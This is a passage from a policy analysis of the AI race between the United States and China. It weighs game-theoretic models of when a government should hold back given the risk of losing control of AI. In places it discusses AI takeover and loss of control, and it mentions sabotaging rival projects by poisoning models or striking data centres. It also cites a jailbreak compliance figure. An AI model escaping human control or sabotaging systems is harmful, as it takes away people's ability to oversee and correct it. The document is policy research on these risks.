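That calculation also assumes that both projects get as far as dangerous AI. If the winner's system determines the outcome for everyone, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's carefulness matters, and a careful developer that drops out lets a careless one win. In a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a country with a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a competitor with a 60 per cent chance. If each is equally likely to win, the race risk is 55 per cent. If the competitor races alone, the risk is 60 per cent, so the ratio is about 1.09 and dropping out makes extinction more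 likely.

Carlsmith thinks the first country in this example has a strong argument for rushing if its competitor will certainly rush. If neither rushes, the risk might be 10 per cent, and a country that then started rushing would raise it to 50 per cent. He also allows for the opposite case, in which a country's own rushing adds to the danger its competitor creates, so it should hold back whatever its competitor does. The trouble with the argument from greater care is that both sides can make it. Washington and Beijing may each believe that its own laboratories are safer, and at least one of them is wrong.

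A leader can also raise the danger by slowing at the wrong moment. In Gan's calibration, where the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall risk of one. The ceiling slows the leader late, when AI is already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Gan contrasts it with rules that spread the delay over the whole period.

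The weight these points deserve depends on why alignment is hard. If developers fail mostly because they rush, an unhurried rival could succeed, and the ratio could be low. If alignment needs decades of research, a rival that finishes a year later is hardly safer. If alignment is impossible, every racer fails and the ratio is 1. So the people who think a race is riskiest don't necessarily have the best case for stepping aside, because what makes the race so dangerous in their view may make a lone racer almost as dangerous.

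Nobody has measured the ratio. With the worked example's values, the strong conclusion holds only if a race would destroy two thirds of the remaining chance of keeping control. Neither the experiment nor the models give good reason to expect one side's participation to have so large an effect, so that conclusion is a possibility that a government should take seriously but a weak basis for policy.

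### Slowing down while ahead

A government that leads the race can slow down without losing. Carlsmith distinguishes dropping out from "burning a lead", in which the leader slows down just enough to use its margin for safety without falling behind. The rival gains nothing from this, so the leader isn't harmed if it was wrong to trust the rival. This works for as long as the lead lasts.

Some precautions use up almost none of a developer's lead. In a 2025 essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the American safety rules then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. He puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit groups that test AI systems, at $5 million and $15 million. From these he estimates that a large company might pay $25 million for similar work, or 0.1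 per cent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, which brings it to 1 per cent. He allows another 1 per cent for later demands such as outside audits.

Alexander says the United States has ten times China's computing power. If safety rules added 2 per cent to its costs, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. He equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, and by that measure the rules would shorten the lead by less than a week. Relaxing export controls on chips could cut the advantage to about twofold, a far greater loss than the safety rules would cause.

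The estimate is rough, but it could be several times too low without affecting his point. The greater limitation is that it covers only rules requiring companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities, not rules requiring them to wait until alignment research catches up. Waiting six months would use up half of a one-year lead or a quarter of a two-year lead. Alexander's figure shows that a government can require cheap precautions while it races, which is a good reason to do so, but it is little guide to how much a government would lose by holding back.

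*America First*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, argues that the United States might be able to hold back on its own without falling behind. American officials and companies accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing the development of those models would slow both countries, and no treaty would be necessary. The essay calls this speculation and notes that Chinese teams have also invented techniques that American laboratories now use. It calls for someone to measure how much of each foreign release derives from public American models.

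The essay suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by slowing their releases more than their internal work. That might give Chinese laboratories less to copy, but it would do little to prevent loss of control inside the American companies, because their most capable systems would be the ones they had not released.

A leader that really halted would keep its lead for only a limited time, even if copying matters as much as the essay supposes. In Gan's calibration, that time is 12 months, or only 4.4 months if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. A leader that keeps advancing, but more slowly than the follower's own research, also loses its lead eventually unless it finishes first. Carlsmith's limit is longer. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate,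 a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a little over two years to match a leader that has stopped, and a rival with a hundredth needs about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, but AI systems that do research could speed up that improvement.

### What the time buys

A reasonable guess, then, is that an American government facing China could gain a year or two by slowing down alone. That is close to the extra time Amodei asks for. Whether it is enough depends on who does the alignment research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the problem quickly, so he wants any restraint to leave room for AI systems to do alignment research. Some people who distrust that approach would rather use the time to raise human intelligence so that people can solve the problem themselves. Carlsmith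 expects biological methods to take more than a decade, far longer than any lead.

He also points out that a pause would postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence, including any protection against disease and other catastrophes. He puts an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year, and the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that would end humanity's prospects at about 0.1 per cent a year. To be worth continuing, a pause must therefore lower the danger from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, and he thinks the first few years would easily do so.

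That low threshold applies to a pause that binds everyone. Gan assumes that a general pause of 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. When the rival races on, that year of research protects people only if the rival gets the results in time and uses them. Carlsmith points out that a developer who drops out can put more resources into safety research and give the results away. This would lower the lone-racer ratio, much as in Grace's spreadsheet, where half the benefit of a player's safety work went to the opponent. But that developer no longer builds the most capable systems, so its methods may not work on them, and a careless defector is the rival least likely to adopt those methods.

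Giving a rival safety research can even backfire. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where enmity is only 0.3, the laggard does not deploy its most powerful version if each attempt carries a risk of disaster above about 17 per cent, and above about 20 per cent the leader holds back too. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would lead both to deploy at full power again, and the overall danger would rise. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, because they deploy dangerous technology anyway and it is better that they have a safer version.

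### Stopping the rival instead

If a rival racing alone is nearly as dangerous as both sides racing, a government can't make anyone much safer by holding back. It may be tempted to make the rival stop instead.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it in second place for good, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat is meant to reduce what a defector stands to gain. Suppose China's payoffs mirror those in the worked example and Beijing sees no risk of losing control. If the United States held back, China could get 1 by racing and winning or 0.8 by keeping to the deal, so the punishment would have to lower its payoff from racing by more than 0.2. If the deal froze an American lead and was worth only 0.4 to Beijing, the punishment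 would have to lower it by more than 0.6, so offering China better terms reduces the need for threats. Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would carry out the threat.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a harsher method, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. When one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider such projects relatively easy to sabotage, and conclude that the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes poisoning models and destroying chip supply chains among the possible steps of escalation, and adds that the arrangement is stable only if each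 side can see what the other is building and can disrupt it.

Both conditions could fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage. That would leave only the threat of a missile strike, a situation they call dangerously unstable. Carlsmith also calls deterrence by sabotage dangerously unstable, and adds that any reliance on force makes war between great powers more likely, which could endanger humanity's whole future. He still sees a use for the threat as a backstop to a treaty. The parties could deliberately build their data centres where the other side can strike them, so that each could enforce the limits if cooperation broke down.

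How much risk of war an official should accept depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that a threat either secures mutual restraint, worth 0.8, or starts a war as bad as loss of control. An official who puts the race risk at 5 per cent values an ordinary race at 0.57, and should make the threat only if the chance of war is below 29 per cent. An official who puts the race risk at 50 per cent values the race at 0.30, and should accept a chance of war of up to just over 60 per cent. Both limits are too high, because the threat might also fail and leave the rival racing. Pessimism about alignment can therefore make a government more willing to attack its rival, as well as more willing to trust it.

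## Is a rival's victory as bad as losing control of AI?

The worked example values a safe victory by the rival at 0.2 and loss of control at 0, so defeat counts as nearly as bad as loss of control. These values are judgements about what people should fear most, not findings from alignment research. Two officials who agree about China's intentions and the race risk could still disagree about these values.

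### Changing the values

The other values stay as they were: 1 for the government's own safe win, 0.8 for mutual restraint and 0.5 for the lone-racer ratio.

Let a rival's victory be worth 0, exactly as bad as loss of control. Each side wins half the time, so a race is worth 0.5 × (1 − p). Holding back against a defector is worth 0 whether or not the defector keeps control. This gives

cost of false trust = 0.5 − 0.5p

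cost of false suspicion = 0.8 − (0.5 − 0.5p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The two mistakes are equally bad at p = 20%. The loss from false trust falls to zero only at p = 100%, so for a government with these values, racing is never the worse choice against a defector.

If a rival's victory is instead worth 0.5, a race is worth 0.75 × (1 − p), and leaving the rival to race alone is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.5p).

cost of false trust = (0.75 − 0.75p) − (0.5 − 0.25p) = 0.25 − 0.5p

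cost of false suspicion = 0.8 − (0.75 − 0.75p) = 0.05 + 0.75p

The costs are equal when p = 0.2/1.25, or 16%, and the strong conclusion starts at p = 50%.

In the final case, the rival's victory is again worth 0.2, and loss of control is worth −4 because it would end humanity's future, not only one country's independence. A race is then worth 0.6 × (1 − p) − 4p, or 0.6 − 4.6p. If only the rival races, the outcome is worth 0.2 × (1 − 0.5p) − 4 × 0.5p, or 0.2 − 2.1p.

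cost of false trust = (0.6 − 4.6p) − (0.2 − 2.1p) = 0.4 − 2.5p

cost of false suspicion = 0.8 − (0.6 − 4.6p) = 0.2 + 4.6p

The weak conclusion now starts at p = 0.2/7.1, or about 3%, and the strong one at p = 0.4/2.5, or 16%.

| Value of rival's safe victory | Value of loss of control | Weak conclusion starts at | Strong conclusion starts at | Required trust at p = 10% | Required trust at p = 50% |
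|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 27% | never | 55% | 43% |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | never | 56% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 18% | 80% | 57% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 16% | 50% | 62% | 0% |
| 0.2 | −4 | 3% | 16% | 19% | 0% |

(The top row is for someone who would rather see nobody in control than see the rival win.)

Joining a race against a defector adds 0.5p to the risk of loss of control. If the race ends safely, joining also gives the government an even chance of replacing the rival's victory with its own. The strong conclusion therefore starts at p = 1/(1 + r), where r is the gap in value between a rival's victory and loss of control, divided by the gap between the government's own victory and the rival's. In the original example r is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which gives 80%. With loss of control at −4, r is 4.2/0.8, or 5.25, which gives 16%. Persuading a hawk that a Chinese victory would be bearable therefore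 works in the same way as persuading them that extinction would be much worse than they had assumed. Either argument makes r larger, which lowers the threshold, but neither works if a lone racer is as dangerous as two, because joining then adds no risk.

Fear of a rival's victory is a weaker reason to race than it seems, because a government that races has an even chance of losing. At a race risk of 10 per cent, required trust is slightly lower for a government that values a rival's victory at 0 than for one that values it at 0.5. A worse view of the rival's victory raises required trust only at higher race risks, so how bad that victory would be matters most to people who are already pessimistic about alignment.

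The severity of loss of control matters to optimists too. The optimistic official from the earlier example had 40 per cent trust in Beijing and needed 62 to hold back. With loss of control at −4, the requirement drops to 39 per cent and the same official should hold back, though only just. (If mutual restraint carried a quarter of the race risk, the requirement would be 43 per cent and the official would still race.)

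### The case that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for that year, argues that powerful AI could remove this limit by automating surveillance and repression. Anthropic also expects AI to shift the military balance. A government could start using a new ability to find software flaws or steer drone swarms within weeks, and could widen its lead by using its models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Anthropic's example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one did, the Communist Party would have had first use of it.

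Amodei describes a worse outcome in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks that if one country's military had very powerful AI and no one else had anything comparable, other countries could defend themselves about as well as mice could against humans. Combined with automated repression, this military advantage could lead to a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. He considers China's ruling party the most likely to establish one, because China has strong AI companies, one-party rule and an existing surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people would probably suffer most.

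If Amodei is right, the main reason to assign a rival's victory a value near zero is that it would be permanent. People have outlived or overthrown many tyrannies, but an AI army would not desert a tyrant as human soldiers sometimes have.

The scenarios in *2028* are much milder. In the bad one, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones. China gains because it puts its models to use faster, its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and its cheap data centres attract customers in poorer countries. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Without a finish line, a country that falls behind can catch up again. The scenario supports Anthropic's case for tighter export controls, which would also benefit the company commercially, but it gives little reason to value a rival's victory near zero.

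Some arguments against a Chinese lead have no bearing on the value of a safe Chinese victory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are preventing, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Only the domination affects the value of a safe Chinese victory, because the alignment risks are already covered by the lone-racer ratio. Anthropic also cites evidence of weak safety practices: only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations, and under a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. This evidence is a reason to fear accidents and misuse, but also using it to lower the value of a safe Chinese victory would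 count the same fault twice.

The value of a rival's victory may also depend on how hard alignment is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many techniques for making AI do what people intend also raise the risk that those people will misuse it catastrophically. A system that reliably obeys its operators would also obey a dictator. If alignment is easy, loss of control is less likely, but a despot's victory would be more secure. A rival that avoided disaster when alignment was hard might still not trust its AI systems enough to rule through them. The worked example leaves out this connection because it holds the value of the rival's victory fixed as p changes.

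### The case that the loser could recover

For the worst outcome, the winner would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would provide one. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could dominate one at level 29.

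They also think such a large lead would be hard to get. Followers can train on the outputs of the leader's models or steal the models. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five means a company can keep out the most capable states. A desperate follower could also sabotage the leader or bomb its data centres. They say losing is far less frightening if nobody gains a decisive advantage, because the other countries could resist together and might catch up.

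Their payoffs reflect only half of this argument. They lower the value of racing alone but leave the value of being left behind at 0, even though the loser should be better off if the winner cannot dominate. The strong conclusion would follow from their table if being left behind were worth more than 1, the value they give to both sides racing.

Even a much stronger country may be unable to impose its will on others. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. But his argument is about whether a country can dominate others without doing unacceptable moral harm, and a ruthless winner might accept more harm. The American failures are therefore better evidence about what the United States could do with a lead in AI than about what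 China could do.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would be leading in. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained units to field drones. He considers a lead dangerous when it gives one side a specific ability that works at scale, that lasts, and that the other side cannot counter. By that test, a Chinese laboratory with something like Mythos Preview and a lead of a few months could have seriously damaged American networks, but the United States would have had a good chance of recovering.

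These objections are convincing when the lead is a matter of months, but less so if AI systems start to improve their successors so quickly that a small lead becomes huge before anyone can copy or steal the leader's systems or bomb its facilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but reply that such rapid progress would also make it harder for the leader to keep control of its AI.

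Someone who is unsure how bad a Chinese victory would be can average the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose a permanent global dictatorship is worth 0 and a bad but recoverable defeat is worth 0.5. The original figure of 0.2 then implies a 60 per cent chance that a Chinese victory would become a permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent should value a Chinese victory at 0.4, and the strong conclusion would then apply from a race risk of 60 per cent instead of 80.

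### What the government's own victory is worth

The gap between the two victories also depends on how good winning would be. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence would give a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. They think this would make a coup much easier, and that the project's speed and secrecy would leave Congress and the public little chance to set limits. Amodei shares some of this worry, because AI weapons and surveillance need so few operators that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its forces on its own people.

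Suppose these dangers reduce the average value of an American victory from 1 to 0.7. A race is worth 0.45 × (1 − p), the loss from false trust is 0.25 − 0.35p, and the loss from false suspicion is 0.35 + 0.45p. False suspicion is therefore the worse mistake at every race risk, including zero. In the example, false trust can be worse only if the government prefers winning to mutual restraint. An American who would prefer agreed limits with China to an American monopoly can therefore accept the weak conclusion without being pessimistic about alignment. The leaders who would control the monopoly may value it more highly than other Americans do.

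### How bad loss of control would be

A government that cares only about its own survival has no obvious reason to value loss of control at −4. Katzke and Futerman model states this way. They assume a state sees being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, so it cannot rank human extinction any lower. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in loss of control or Chinese domination. The United States considers both outcomes equally bad, so it takes the lower risk and builds.

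The result changes if extinction is moderately worse than domination. Suppose Chinese superintelligence would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. By not building, the United States reduces the chance of loss of control from 10 to 2 per cent but accepts an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. Building is therefore the worse choice if loss of control is more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8) as bad as domination. In the worked example, a value of −4 makes loss of control about six times as bad as a rival's victory, when both are compared with the government's own win.

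Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton for an extreme version of this view. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman don't rely on his view, because they want to show that even selfish states should prefer mutual restraint. But the strong conclusion depends on a similar view unless the risk from racing is very high or a rival's victory is fairly tolerable.

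Tom Davidson leans towards the opposite ranking in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that developers train AI systems to be honest and kind, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in people. A person who seized the world would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic in ways an AI would not. But he acknowledges that an AI that took over would be one whose training had failed, that its values might be much stranger than any human's, and that future systems may learn mostly from tasks that reward success rather than decency.

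Someone who agrees with Davidson and expects a Chinese victory to be such a takeover belongs in the top row of the table. They would race a defector even if they were certain that the race would end in loss of control, although if the race risk is above 27 per cent, they too should regard false suspicion as the worse mistake. But Davidson's argument applies equally to an American who seized power, so it also lowers the value of winning. He also mostly compares what the victors would do with the future, whereas a government responsible for people alive now would have to consider whether those people would survive, and a dictator has more use for living subjects than an indifferent AI does.

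### Whether decisive power makes loss of control more likely

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the hawk's own assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They say an AI strong enough to defeat China's military would also be strong enough to defeat its owner's, so anyone who thinks winning would be decisive should also be very afraid of losing control.

They divide risk into how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Their argument about severity holds almost by definition, since an uncontrolled system that could defeat any army would threaten everybody. But that power doesn't by itself make a failure more likely, because it doesn't give the system a reason to disobey. A larger dam likewise floods more land if it bursts, but its size alone doesn't make it more likely to burst.

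An AI system's power has some effect on the chance of losing control of it, because one of the conditions Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control is that the system can undermine human control. A misaligned system that is too weak to resist its owners causes an accident, but a strong enough one could cause a catastrophe. More power can therefore raise the chance of loss of control only up to the chance that the system is misaligned, unless something else makes misalignment more likely.

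For that, Katzke and Futerman need their separate argument that a decisive advantage would come from a sudden jump in ability. They think a gradual rise to dominance is unlikely, because the losing states would see it coming and could interfere, and because the gains would spread across borders. This forecast of how AI will develop is plausible, but it supports only a higher probability of loss of control, not the high probability they conclude with. For example, a jump that raised the risk from 1 to 3 per cent would still leave it low. Neither figure would deter a hawk under the original values. If loss of control is valued at −4, the increase would be just enough to reach the weak conclusion.

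Decisive power also makes a rival's victory worse. For a state that counts domination and extinction as equally bad, r falls to zero and the strong conclusion no longer holds. Assuming decisive power therefore gives that state no reason to hold back against a rival that defects, though it does make mutual restraint more attractive.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. But a person can consistently fear both outcomes, as Amodei does when he says that Chinese projects would be dangerous even if they avoided the alignment risks. The hawk's case depends on AI being both powerful enough to dominate a great power and likely to stay under control. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt that AI will be both, but they don't rule it out.

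Mateusz describes the reverse case, in which an AI system might be able to wreck or take over human civilisation without reliably letting either side dominate the other. A rival's victory would then be tolerable but loss of control would still be a catastrophe, so r would be large. People who expect such AI have the best reason to hold back even against a defector, provided their own side's racing adds to the danger.

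## What published models of AI races find when the risk changes

The thresholds so far come from one small model. Economists, philosophers and policy researchers have built others, with different players and payoffs, and they use most of them to find equilibria. In an equilibrium, each side's choice is its best reply, meaning the choice that serves it best given what the other side does, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

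### Two orderings of the same payoffs

If two states can each race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes. A state ranks them in almost the same order in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma.

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Racing alone | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | Racing alone |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Holding back alone | Holding back alone |

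In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a race is the only equilibrium. In the trust dilemma (the stag hunt), both outcomes are equilibria. According to the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), the common view that nobody can risk stopping comes from assuming that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

As in the worked example, enough danger swaps the top two rows and turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If the bottom two rows also swap, the strong conclusion holds.

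The payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 that Katzke and Futerman give the United States and China follow the order of the right-hand column. Their table makes sense only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff, the reverse of the usual convention. They chose the payoffs by hand, and the table accounts for danger only through them. It does not use the 10 per cent chance of loss of control from their separate example. With the worked example's values, that chance would be too low to produce this ordering, which requires a lone racer's risk to be more than 20 per cent.

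Katzke and Futerman also count the danger of a great-power war and of a collapse of democracy at home, and these could make up the difference. Their weakest assumption is how much worse all these dangers make a race than restraint. They say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint, but while the ordering does hold, their claim that inspections could be far from perfect does not. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 67 per cent sure that its rival was cooperating, rather than 11 per cent.

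### A cost that both countries pay

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the ordering from a formula. In their model, two countries each choose a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both go at the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for every kind of catastrophe that haste might cause.

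Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever the other country does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma when c is the larger. Suppose A is 1, B is 0.2 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the game changes when c passes 0.2.

More danger also makes restraint a better choice for a country that is unsure what its rival will do. In this example, a country should keep to the normal pace if the chance that its rival will do so is above 0.2/c. This threshold falls from 67 per cent when c is 0.3 to 20 per cent when c is 1, but it never reaches zero.

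This result depends on the model's weakest assumption, that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which makes the lone-racer ratio 1. The cost applies even when the careful country finishes first. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among their limitations. If a second racer added more than 0.2 to the cost, holding back would become the best reply to racing.

They also model a race with many rounds, each of which may or may not bring artificial general intelligence. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If it is unlikely to arrive in any one round, these returns matter more than the prize, and each country can deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. The threat works only if both countries earn more before it arrives by keeping to the normal pace than by both accelerating, which the model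 leaves open. Where the prize still outweighs the danger, restraint becomes harder to sustain as the countries get closer to artificial general intelligence.

A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives less reason for hope about repeated play. It starts with a single-round game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Adding dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

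### When a pause is the best reply to racing

Roussel and colleagues built a model in which the strong conclusion can hold. Two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, compared with no chance if it wins after pausing. Each state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and loss of control by either state at −C.

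The 15 per cent figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Their forecasts were about AI in general, not the risk run by the winner of a race, so the figure is best read as an assumption.

A pausing state can still win in this model, so a pause is closer to careful development than to a strict moratorium. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where

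B = (risk taken by a racer) ÷ σ

and σ is what the paper calls technological uncertainty. With a risk of 0.15 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times. Between two equally strong states, a lone racer therefore wins 82 per cent of the time, and the state that paused wins 18 per cent.

Let W be 1, so that a rival's safe win is worth nothing. If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses wins half the time, safely, and gets 0.5. A state that races gets

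0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

The two are equal when C is about 1.6. Above this Cooperation Threshold, a pause is the best reply to a pause. If the rival races, the two choices are worth

race: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C

pause: 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C = 0.182 − 0.123C

These are equal when C is about 8.9, the Unilateral Break Threshold. A state should pause against a racer only if loss of control is at least nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good. The threshold is so high because pausing only reduces the danger from 15 to 12.3 per cent, a lone-racer ratio of 0.82, and all of that reduction comes from the chance that the pausing state wins anyway.

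The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". For equally strong states, a cost below 1.6 leads to Preemption, where a race is the only equilibrium. A cost between 1.6 and 8.9 leads to Trust, where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. A cost above 8.9 leads to Safe Harmony, where both states pause.

The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 88 per cent of races in which both states made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner's best reply to a racing Laggard is to pause, since it would still win 62 per cent of the time. The Laggard's best reply to that pause is to race. This resembles a leader using its lead to work on safety, though here the leader may lose the race.

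Doubling σ to 0.2, a value the paper also uses, lowers the Cooperation Threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the Unilateral Break Threshold from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures how much luck, rather than speed or strength, decides the winner. Nobody knows the right value for σ.

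The paper's formulas can also show what happens when the risk varies instead of the cost, but the result depends on whether B changes too. If alignment turns out to be harder than people expected, the same haste becomes more dangerous without making anyone faster, so B should stay at 1.5 as the risk rises. In the published formula, though, B is proportional to the risk, so cutting corners also adds more speed when the race is more dangerous. The table below applies both versions to two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Only the row for 15 per cent uses a combination from the paper.

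| Risk run by a racing winner | Cooperation Threshold, B fixed at 1.5 | Unilateral Break Threshold, B fixed at 1.5 | Cooperation Threshold, as published | Unilateral Break Threshold, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 21 |
| 50% | below 0 | 0.7 | about 0 | 73 |

(At a threshold of zero, a state should pause even if loss of control is no worse than the rival's victory.)

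If the speed gain is fixed, more risk favours restraint in every respect. At a 5 per cent risk, pausing against a racer is justified only if loss of control is at least 32 times as bad as a win is good. At 50 per cent, it can be justified even if loss of control is less bad than a win is good. In the published version, where the speed gain is not fixed, more risk still makes mutual pausing easier to sustain, but it makes pausing against a racer much harder to justify because the state that pauses is almost certain to lose. At a 50 per cent risk, the racer's odds of winning are about 148 times as good as the other state's.

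The link between risk and speed is the model's weakest assumption. The fixed-speed version is the right one for asking how alignment difficulty should affect policy, while the published version suits a state deciding how many corners to cut. A 30 per cent race risk could therefore be a fairly good reason to stop alone or a poor one, depending on whether the risk comes from the technology or from very fast, careless rivals.

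Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether any government treats loss of control as 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about their paper, concedes that the major powers still appear to give the benefits of racing more weight than the dangers.

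### Danger that lasts as long as the race

The models above treat the race as a single gamble or a series of identical rounds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) responds to Amodei's call for pacing with a model in which the danger depends on how far capabilities have run ahead of safety. Two companies that care only about profit can each change speed at any time, from zero (stopped) to one (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between zero and one. No disaster can happen while the more capable company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time. The hazard is the rate of such disasters, so a hazard of 0.1 a year means roughly a 10 per cent chance each year.

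A company that races raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, which is smaller. Suppose α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. If both race, each company's profit grows at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 per cent a year. If both pace, which here means going at half speed to stay level with safety research, profit grows by 10 per cent a year. Pacing therefore costs 10 percentage points of growth and removes the hazard. It is the better of the two for both companies when

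hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

With a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, joint pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times current annual profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + hazard), which is also 5 at a hazard of 0.1 and falls to 4 at 0.15. (This arithmetic assumes that the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If it grows with the distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant.)

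Below a hazard of 0.1, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between 0.1 and 0.2, both are equilibria, as in a trust dilemma. Above 0.2, which is (1 − g) × α, pacing remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not. The upper threshold is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up 20 percentage points of its own growth without reducing its rival's.

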